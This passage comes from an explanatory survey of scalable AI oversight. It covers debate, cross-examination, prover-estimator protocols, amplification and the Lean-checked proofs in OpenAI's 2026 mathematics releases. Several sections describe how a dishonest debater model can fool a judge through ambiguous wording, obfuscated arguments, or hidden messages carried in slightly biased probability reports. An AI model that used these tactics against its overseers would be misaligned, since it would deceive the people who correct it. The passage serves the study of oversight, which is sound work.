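An overseer who can follow every line of a solution is more likely to understand why the answer is right than one who only makes random checks. But these were school problems, and Recchia and colleagues think it plausible that solutions become harder for people to follow as the problems get more difficult.

A verifier that learns from examples may also have weaknesses that a prover can exploit. Zhang and colleagues describe later work on "self-proving models" by Amit and colleagues, who use a fixed procedure to question the model about each answer. The procedure is sound against every prover, but this approach works only for problems where someone already knows how to design such a procedure.

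A model can also help an overseer by criticising the answer. Recchia and colleagues report a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they found unaided. A critique can reduce the overseer's work to a single check, as when it points the manager to the invoice for entry 612. But it can mislead her if she accepts it without making that check. Zhang and colleagues cite another experiment in which models' explanations helped people check facts more efficiently but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

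Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of oversight record whether the judge reached the right verdict, but not whether she found the real flaw. A manager who rejects a bad ledger because of a harmless entry is right by luck and may well approve the next bad one. They published five sets of problems, on subjects from medicine to the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in flawed solutions, so that researchers can test whether judges find the real flaw.

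### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics has the most extreme case so far of people receiving arguments they can't easily check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Some of the manuscripts are hard even for specialists. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes a mathematician whose colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

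About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Unlike Freivalds' check, this one involves no randomness. If the proof adds no assumptions and skips no steps, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone trusts or understands the author.

A formal check doesn't show that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A formal statement can therefore look right but mean something else. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

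A formal check also doesn't show whether a proof is original. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in an earlier set from OpenAI used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had supplied Lean proofs for that set and had taken responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

The day after publishing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some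 to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

Experts have looked more closely at two other OpenAI results. One concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound, and it asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. They checked whether the formal version, about a million lines of code, matched the problem, and in November they said they were satisfied. But they also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. If they are right that the formal version matches the problem, they know that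 the theorem is true without fully understanding why.

A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that OpenAI has not proved what the official problem asks for. It quotes the problem's authors, who exclude a weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, and says that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Running Lean again can't settle this. Someone who understands the problem well has to judge whether the formal statement captures it. That is far less work than following 1,147 pages, but few people could do it.

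The other result is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who reads the paper to understand why the result is true is studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked. Her position is similar to that of the manager whose model gives a sensible explanation that isn't the reason for its verdict.

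## What does a debate between models give the judge beyond their verdicts?

A manager who checks random entries in a ledger will probably miss the one bad entry. She would do much better with a helper who knew where the error was and had a reason to point it out. Debate is meant to provide that helper by training a second model to argue against the first.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game for two models and a human judge:

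1. Both models see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model wins.

The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts each model to win as often as possible. The judge might be told to choose the model that said the most useful true thing. But a model wins by convincing the judge, whether or not it is right, so the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it is true in a particular setting.

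"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when a model gives up because it has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The models follow one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. A model that switches to Hawaii during the debate loses because it has abandoned the answer it was defending.

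### Ten halvings

Suppose one model, the defender, gives the ledger's income for the year as £3,200,000. The other, the challenger, gives £3,160,000 because it counts the £40,000 in entry 612 as a deposit. The manager can't add up 1,000 entries in an afternoon, let alone check them.

So the defender has to give a separate total for each half of the ledger, £1,500,000 for entries 1–500 and £1,700,000 for entries 501–1,000. The manager checks that these add up to £3,200,000. The challenger says the second total is wrong, so the defender has to split that half in two, and the challenger again chooses the part it thinks is wrong. The dispute narrows to entries 501–750, then 501–625, and after ten halvings in all, to entry 612. The manager has done ten additions and has one entry to check.

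A defender whose figure is wrong can't avoid this by giving correct totals for both halves, because they wouldn't add up to that figure. At least one of the totals it gives must therefore be wrong, and a challenger that knows the ledger can always choose that half. If the defender's figure is right, a dishonest challenger has no wrong total to choose, and the manager will find that the last entry is correct.

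She still has to be able to judge that entry, and she can't tell from the invoice whether a deposit counts as income. The models have to keep arguing until they reach a question she can answer, such as whether the company would have to return the money if it never delivered the goods. If they can't find one, she still can't settle the dispute, even though halving the ledger has narrowed it.

Without the debate, the manager would have had two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", and known only that one model was mistaken. The debate gave her an opponent with a reason to look for errors, and subtotals that the defender couldn't change later. It also narrowed the dispute to a single entry she could check. She now knows the income figure is wrong, where the error is and how large it is. She may also understand why it is an error, if the question about returning the money made that clear.

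She would have learned much less if the accounts had been right. She would have checked one correct entry, but the total depends on all 1,000. Irving and colleagues make the same point about debates in general. The reason for an answer is the whole tree of possible arguments and replies, and the judge sees only one path through it. They compare her to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go and concludes that the winner is probably stronger, without being able to judge the moves. If both models are strong, the path is good evidence for the answer because the challenger would have found any mistake, but the judge may still not understand why the answer is right.

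She also learns only about the question the models debated. If a clerk had left out a £40,000 sale as well, the two errors would cancel out and the total would be right. An honest defender would win a debate about the total, even though entry 612 would still be wrong.

People who use the model later may not see a debate. Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly for training, and say that a trained model can give its answer without one. The manager would then again have to rely on the verdict alone, although she would have a better reason to trust it.

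### How far debate could reach in theory

Irving and colleagues estimate what debate could achieve by replacing the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. A program that tries every possible combination is far slower, because each extra symbol in the question can double the number of steps.

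Computer scientists sort questions into classes by how hard they are to answer. P contains the questions that the judge can answer alone in polynomial time. NP contains those where she can check a "yes" answer if someone shows her the right evidence. For example, finding out whether a conference can have a timetable without clashes may be hard, but checking a proposed timetable is easy. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is which player would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both played perfectly.

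A single model that presents evidence lets the judge answer questions in NP. With two models and a polynomial number of turns, she can answer questions of the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means the defender can open with a statement x₀ such that, whatever the challenger replies (x₁), the defender can respond with a statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H accepts the answer to question q. Questions of this form make up PSPACE. So for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both models play optimally.

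The ten halvings are a small version of the same paper's example about counting primes. There are about 10³⁰ whole numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, far too many to test one by one. But two models that disagree about how many of them are prime need only 100 halvings to narrow their disagreement to a single number, and the judge can test whether that number is prime.

The result assumes that both models have unlimited computing power and never play badly, and that the judge applies her procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

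### Why people needed cross-examination

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of models. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, before a judge who found the problem confusing. One problem asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

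At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, but this didn't work reliably, even with bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters avoided questions and steered attention away from weak parts of their arguments. For example, when an honest debater asked what would happen if the ice varied in density, his opponent asked what he meant and then posed another question. The team therefore made debaters set out their arguments as short lists of claims. Each round then dealt with an objection from the round before, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

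This made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters could still use words with more than one meaning. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so water spills out of the tub. "Its displacement" could mean the water pushed aside by the ice alone, which does increase but doesn't make the tub spill. It could also mean the water pushed aside by the ice and the air together, which would make the tub spill if it increased, but it doesn't. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part of his argument under attack, and his opponent had only 250 characters to explain the trick to the judge.

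The team's solution was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a statement, and show the judge the answer. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the other debater later attacked, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that is false on that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge that they conflict.

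Developers can save a copy of a model but not of a person, so for the human trials the team suggested substituting a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. A model that called entry 612 "a completed sale" would likewise have to answer before it knew whether the manager would check the payment or the delivery.

Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends debate from the complexity class PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, in which the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. This suggested that debate could work for any answer supported by a human-readable argument, however long the argument was.

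### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Further human trials made that look too optimistic. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, though neither can find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they had studied.

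Suppose a defender gives an argument of 1,000 steps with exactly one wrong step. The challenger has other evidence showing that the conclusion is false, but can't identify the wrong step. Repeatedly halving the argument no longer helps, because the challenger has to guess which half contains the mistake each time. It has about one chance in 1,000 of guessing correctly ten times in a row. Otherwise the judge arrives at a sound step, and the defender wins.

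The judge can't just believe a challenger who says that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about an argument with 1,000 sound steps. Almost every step in a flawed argument may also be right, so she would have to check a large share of the steps to tell it from a sound one.

Barnes and Christiano use a very large number, RSA-2048, to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to be sure which.

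They also describe how to make such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater then defends each assertion in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and the debater doesn't know which one either.

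Even honest debaters have to give arguments that differ from the reasoning that led them to their answers, so a judge can't use that difference to spot an obfuscated argument. A physicist may reject an approach because similar approaches have gone wrong before, which is a good reason for her but not one a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step. Debate is therefore least useful when a model knows something from having seen many examples.

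If the debaters have limited computing power, debate lets the judge decide only questions in the complexity class MA, rather than PSPACE or NEXP. MA is roughly NP with some randomness allowed in the checking, so it covers only answers whose proof a debater can write out. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a debate if the argument is small enough for random checks to find a mistake, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it contains many mistakes. Later protocols rely on one or the other of these conditions.

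### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the defender has to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge rules on that step. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, for example, the defender would have to write out every division instead of just asserting the result, which is far too much work for any computer.

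*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the judge has to answer the same number of questions however long the argument is. The main assumption is that the models can write the argument in a form that careful people could have checked. The method suits a long contract, where a model can predict how a person would judge each clause and point to the one she would reject. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that a human-readable version of the argument may be too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own computation is short.

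The judge can need a very large number of answers, even if that number is fixed. If people's judgements vary at random, the judge has to estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a formula for how many times, which depends on K, a measure of how sensitive the computation is to errors in these probabilities. If K is 1, the judge needs more than eight million answers about the disputed step. A practical version might need far fewer, because researchers choose such formulas to make a proof work.

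Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge has to read. They treat the argument as a circuit, which is a calculation made of simple steps that each combine two bits (0s or 1s) into one. The defender writes down the result of every step, and the challenger points to a wrong one. The judge reads the challenger's message, the disputed result and the two bits that went into it. For a calculation with s steps, she reads at most

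log₂(s) + 3 bits

This is about 13 bits for 1,000 steps and 33 bits for a billion. Ten of the 13 bits identify the step, just as ten halvings identify an entry in the ledger. For essentially every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits she has to read grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

The result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. As with Freivalds' check, a judge who has read 33 bits of a billion-step calculation can know that the calculation is right without understanding why.

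### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Writing out every step is a heavy burden. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that writes software and would have to document how every piece of the code works. Their own protocol lets the defender split its claim into parts without writing out everything beneath them, and the challenger no longer has to find the mistake:

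1. The defender splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The challenger estimates how likely each of them is to be true.
3. The defender picks an estimate that it says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim that the defender picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

The defender earns points according to how wrong the estimates were, but only if it was right about the direction. In every round except the last, the protocol compares the challenger's new estimate with its previous one. In the last round, it compares the new estimate with the person's judgement.

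Suppose the defender splits its obfuscated argument into all 1,000 steps at once. The challenger says that one of them is wrong and gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. If the defender picks a sound step and says that 99.9% was too low, it gains only 0.001 points. If it picks the faulty step, it loses 0.999. A defender that can't tell which step is faulty will pick a sound one 999 times for every time it picks the faulty one. On average it gains nothing, so the challenger has defeated the argument without knowing where the mistake is.

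But a dishonest challenger could give the same estimates for 1,000 sound steps, and an honest defender would then gain only 0.001. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps has a ρ of 1,000. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies show this has a ρ of only about 4, because a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

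Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest defender with a stable argument can win against any challenger, provided it can answer every question the argument raises. They also prove that an honest challenger can beat a dishonest defender on average with a comparable amount of computation, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a correct argument that is unstable, but it doesn't reward obfuscation. They suggest that models could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use this protocol for less precise ones. In July 2026 they corrected an error in their definition of stability.

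The guarantee for the challenger holds only on average across questions, and only once the defender's strategy is fixed. The computing the challenger needs rises very steeply with the number of smaller claims in each round, so in practice the defender would have to split its argument into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good challenger exists by describing a procedure that nobody can run, because every step requires knowing the right answers.

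### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol with simpler rules. The defender splits its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The challenger can then choose one of these to debate further. If it instead shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on individual claims, the defender loses immediately.

Suppose the defender says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some statistical assumption. If it says 66 of them do, but the majority are in fact against the assumption, at least 17 of the 66 must be false examples. A challenger that picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If the defender says only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false example could overturn the conclusion. The challenger points this out and wins without checking any papers.

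If the argument has d levels, the challenger has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a lie in each debate. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so 191 independent debates would give the challenger at least a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. Without debate, if each claim depended on 99 others, the judge would have to check each of the 970,299 claims at the bottom. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking people questions.

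The defender must still be able to find a robust argument, and the judge must be right about the last claim in the debate. An argument that a plan is safe isn't robust if it depends on each of the plan's 1,000 parts being safe. Its ρ is 1,000, so the judge would need about 1,000 debates. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a plan if the defender can write out every part in a form that a person can check. If the defender can't, none of these protocols lets an honest defender show that the plan is safe.

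### Can models learn to win honestly?

Even when a protocol makes honesty the best strategy, models may fail to learn it in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that don't know exactly how the judge decides. In each round, the models receive a question, propose an answer and debate it. They then learn how the judge ruled, but not whether the answer was right. Lechner and colleagues count the wrong answers the models propose.

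Researchers have found problems that opposing debaters can't learn to solve, but that two cooperating models can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating models can choose the debates they'll learn most from about the judge's standards, while opponents choose the ones they expect to win. This is a reason to consider other ways of training. But an overseer trusts a debate partly because the challenger gains by exposing the defender's mistakes, and a cooperating partner doesn't have that incentive.

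The judge's own mistakes can also cause the model to make many more. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that a model could learn after d mistakes if the judge were always right. If she rules wrongly k times, the model makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. For d = 10 and k = 50, that is on the order of 500 mistakes. In ordinary learning from correct answers, 50 wrong labels would cause about 50 extra mistakes, plus a number that grows more slowly. These are constructed worst cases, and nobody knows how often real training resembles them. But they show that a judge who is nearly always right doesn't guarantee that the model will be too.

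### True statements that mislead

Holland and colleagues point out that even if training succeeds and the judge always reaches the right verdict, the debaters can still choose which true statements to make, how to phrase them and in what order. A challenger that wants the manager to distrust a particular clerk can win the debate about entry 612 honestly while mentioning the clerk's name at every step. The manager correctly concludes that the accounts are wrong, and may also conclude that the clerk is careless, although she has seen only one of his entries.

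To study this, Holland and colleagues use the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the defender reports a probability for each step. The judge accepts slightly wrong reports because she can only estimate the right figure herself. If K is 1, she accepts any error smaller than about 0.17 percentage points. A defender can report 50.1% where the right figure is 50%, and make similar errors at many steps, always in the direction that supports some hidden message. Each report reveals very little, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing the defender's chance of winning.

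This shows that a debate can carry a hidden message, but not that a person would notice or believe it. The clerk example is closer to what an overseer should worry about, though the mathematics doesn't cover it directly. All the guarantees that researchers have proved for debate apply only to the verdict. They don't extend to the manager's impression of why the accounts are wrong or who is to blame, which comes from statements that the models chose in order to win.

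Holland and colleagues suggest that the challenger should also check whether the defender's reports are biased in the same direction over several rounds. This would limit persistent bias, but it would give the judge more work and wouldn't prevent every hidden message. Barnes and Christiano had found a related problem in their human trials, where dishonest debaters made true claims that together gave a false impression. They added a question to each round about which answer the claims really supported, and the debaters could argue about that too. The added question would help the manager if the misleading claims were about the accounts, but it wouldn't stop her from blaming the clerk, because neither model has to defend an answer about him.

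## Does anyone understand an answer put together by amplification?

In a debate about the ledger, the manager reads one of the 1,000 entries, whereas in amplification people or models read all of them, each reading only a few. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks they call "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system. One person can't do such a task or judge whether a model has done it well, but she may be able to split it into easier questions.

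### How the training works

Training repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that answer by itself, and the cycle starts again with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can do alone. Suppose she can check ten ledger entries and add up the income in them. Once the model has learned to do this, she can take 100 entries, give ten to each of ten copies of the model, and add up their subtotals. Once the model can handle 100 entries, she can do the same with 1,000. At each stage she and the copies together do better than one copy would, and the model learns to match them.

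A person can't answer all the questions that training requires, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how she would split questions and combine answers. This second model then takes her place for most of the work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies also inspect the model whenever training changes it.

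### A tree of 111 people

If everything went well, the trained model would answer roughly as an enormous team of people would. For the ledger, 100 people each check ten entries and report a subtotal. Ten others each add up ten of those subtotals and report to the manager. The team has 111 people, including the manager, who sees only ten numbers. A ledger with a million entries would need 111,111 people, but the manager would still see only ten numbers.

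The person who checks entries 611–620 notices that entry 612 is a deposit, so they leave out the £40,000. The manager's total is then £3,160,000 instead of the clerk's £3,200,000.

Suppose each person makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others. A subtotal for 100 entries depends on 11 people, and the chance that all 11 are correct is 0.99¹¹, or about 90%. The chance that all 111 people are correct is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33%.

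The team therefore needs a way to correct errors. If three people do each job and the team takes the majority answer, a job goes wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance that all 111 jobs are right rises to about 97%. For the ledger with a million entries, seven people per job would give about 96%, so a much larger ledger needs only a few more people per job.

But this works only if people make different mistakes. If all three people who check entry 612 think that any payment from a customer is income, they will confirm the wrong subtotal. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such a mistake. To catch it, the team would have to ask a different question, such as whether the company has delivered the goods for each recorded sale.

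Splitting a question can also change the answer that the same people give. Kenneth Boyd discusses a puzzle of this kind, due to Philip Pettit, in *Group Understanding*. Suppose entry 612 is wrong only if the customer paid in advance *and* the goods were still undelivered at the end of the year. Three people look at the records:

| | Paid in advance? | Still undelivered? | Entry wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
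| Person A | Yes | No | No |
| Person B | No | Yes | No |
| Person C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The team concludes that the entry is wrong if it votes on the two smaller questions and combines the results, but fine if it votes on the entry itself, and more votes don't settle which procedure to use.

### Who understands the total?

The manager at the top may know that income was £3,160,000, if she has good reason to trust the team. But she can't tell from the ten subtotals why the clerk's figure was different. The person who read entry 612 understands the error best but never sees the total.

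The manager can ask why the subtotal for entries 601–700 is lower than the clerk's. The team answers that entry 612 is a deposit, and if she already sees why a deposit is a debt, she now understands what was wrong. The team can therefore explain its answer to her one branch at a time, if she knows what to ask about.

She might also understand the upper part of an answer while taking the rest on trust. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person compares two transit designs by asking about their usefulness, costs and risks, then decides how much each matters. She may understand that one design is better because it serves more people for slightly more money, even if she doesn't know where the passenger forecasts came from. This seems to be real understanding, though it wouldn't help her notice a bad forecast.

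Some philosophers think a group as a whole can understand something. Boyd distinguishes two views. On the deflationary view, a group understands something only if all or most of its members do, so the team of 111 would not count as understanding its answer. On the inflationary view, which Boyd defends, a group can understand something that none of its members understands.

The main difficulty for the inflationary view is that understanding requires grasping how reasons support a conclusion, and it isn't clear how a group could do that. Boyd compares it to four friends who pull a man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone. The friends grip the rope as a group. Similarly, he says, a group grasps something if the reasons are represented somewhere within it, its members rely on each other, and they recognise that they are working towards a shared goal that none of them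 could reach alone.

Boyd describes a garage with one specialist each for brakes, wheels and engines. They trust each other and talk, so they can work out that a strange noise comes from the brakes and the alignment together. At a second garage, equally skilled mechanics distrust each other and keep redoing each other's work. They fix the cars too, but none of them could tell the owner what caused the noise. Boyd concludes that only the first garage understands the noise.

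The team of 111 could resemble either garage. Someone told to add ten numbers may not know there is an audit. If entry 212 records a sale and entry 840 records its cancellation, the team will miss the connection unless someone thinks to ask about cancelled sales. The two people who read those entries never speak, and the people above them see only subtotals.

Other philosophers doubt that we need to treat groups themselves as understanding anything. Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, argue that "the medical community understands how the virus spreads" is a loose way of saying that at least one member understands this, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated it in the way the community expects. On their view, we can say that astronomers understood planetary orbits in 1543 because Copernicus did, even though most of his colleagues rejected his theory.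 They apply this only to whole disciplines and leave open what to say about laboratories and co-authors. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues more generally that solving a problem as a group requires many agents, but not a further agent made up of them.

If models do most of the work, it is also unclear whether they can belong to such a group. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that they can't, because a member has to recognise its dependence on the others, and models lack the sense of self that this requires. DuVall considers the objection that models do represent their own limitations and what others have told them, and replies that recognition also requires caring about the outcome. DuVall claims that a lack of caring is why Boyd's second garage fails, but Boyd blames distrust and poor communication. DuVall also accepts as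 a group four pupils who perform a scene from *Romeo and Juliet* with no interest in each other, so the requirement to care seems too strong.

The closest human comparison to amplification is probably a large scientific collaboration, such as the one behind the 99-author physics paper Hardwig discusses. Boyd imagines a large laboratory studying how a virus replicates, and thinks the laboratory can understand the process even if most people work only with their own team, because the teams rely on each other. But scientists in a collaboration can question each other for years, and an author who is puzzled by a number can find the colleague who calculated it. In amplification, by contrast, a separate copy of the model answers each smaller question.

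Training also leaves the manager with no team to question, even if the original team understood the ledger. Christiano and colleagues say that the trained model will generally not follow the steps by which the person split the question, and may learn to treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since solving the parts separately can be very inefficient. But when the manager later asks for a total, she gets only a number from a single model. If she asks it to split up the question again, the subtotals it gives her may have little to do with how it reached that number.

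People can also work together to supervise a task that none of them could do. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses labels that only identify a particular answer as wrong. For example, a heart specialist might rule out one of four diagnoses without knowing which of the others is right. Suppose specialists rule out one wrong answer to each question at random, and the model has chosen the ruled-out answer 5% of the time. Each of its mistakes had a one in three chance of being the ruled-out answer, so it must be wrong about 15% of the time. The specialists have measured the model's accuracy, although perhaps none of them fully understands any of the cases.

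### What happens when people try it

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, with a simple program in place of the person. In one task, the model had to say where an item would end up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. The program split a question about 40 repetitions into two questions about 20 each. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of right answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each further level of splitting. The researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

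Early tests with people had mixed results. In 2020 Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, tried factored evaluation, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Zhang and colleagues report that the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In 2021 Wu and colleagues used a similar idea to summarise books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had covered the whole book. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, call this an early success on a realistic task. However, the summaries can omit details that become important later. If the summary of chapter two of a detective novel leaves out an unlocked window, nobody working from the summaries can see why it matters in chapter thirty.

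In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* listed iterated amplification among the methods that researchers had not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Two tests in 2026 came closer, but they partly reversed the roles of people and model. The model split the question and combined the answers, while people helped with the parts it was unsure about. Researchers did not train a new model on the results of either test.

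Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question, answer the parts and state its confidence in each answer. People answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%, and could overrule it on the others. The researchers tried this on the questions the model was least sure about. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on factual questions. It didn't rise on three sets of questions about whether someone was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model broke these questions into parts about the conversation's topic, which don't help anyone decide whether a speaker is lying. The samples were small, with only about 30 questions about long texts and 10 or so from each deception set.

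In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 3,957 questions and 416 raters. They took the most common answer of three raters to each question. When a Gemini model broke the questions down, the raters' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They also became less likely to recognise unsafe plans for an AI agent (84.9%, down from 89.7%). Shi and colleagues say they can't be sure the assistance caused these differences.

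The raters had little to do except review the model's work. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. This is a serious problem for oversight, because the overseer is there to catch the model's errors, and the manager doesn't check ten plausible subtotals by adding them up.

### Insights that don't divide

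The main objection to amplification is that people can reach some insights only by having many things in mind at once. Suppose a company doesn't review payments under £5,000, and a clerk steals from it through 30 false invoices of £4,990 each. Someone who read the whole ledger might notice the pattern, but a person who reads only ten entries will usually see at most one of the false invoices and have no reason to be suspicious.

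Once anyone suspects the clerk, though, the team can easily count the payments between £4,900 and £5,000. So splitting a question may work well for checking an idea but poorly for coming up with one. The results on deception fit this, since people may be able to spot a lie only by comparing remarks from different parts of a conversation.

The best reply is that amplification doesn't need every insight to be divisible into smaller parts. Christiano and colleagues require only that a person with several copies does better than one copy alone, even if the improvement is small and the method is wasteful. The copies can also work one after another. The manager could ask one how a dishonest clerk might hide payments, then have others look for each pattern it suggests. Human organisations often achieve far more than their members could alone, despite office politics and conflicting interests, which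 the copies shouldn't have.

Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about safety research. Deciding whether a new AI agent is scheming might involve judging how relevant a certain experiment is. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong judgement could undermine the whole conclusion. But splitting up the question still helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole.

This reply seems right, but it works only if the improvement continues through every round of training and is larger than what the model loses when it imitates the team. It also doesn't help much with concepts that take years to learn. If nobody on the team has the concept of a deposit as a debt, nobody will ask whether entry 612 is one.

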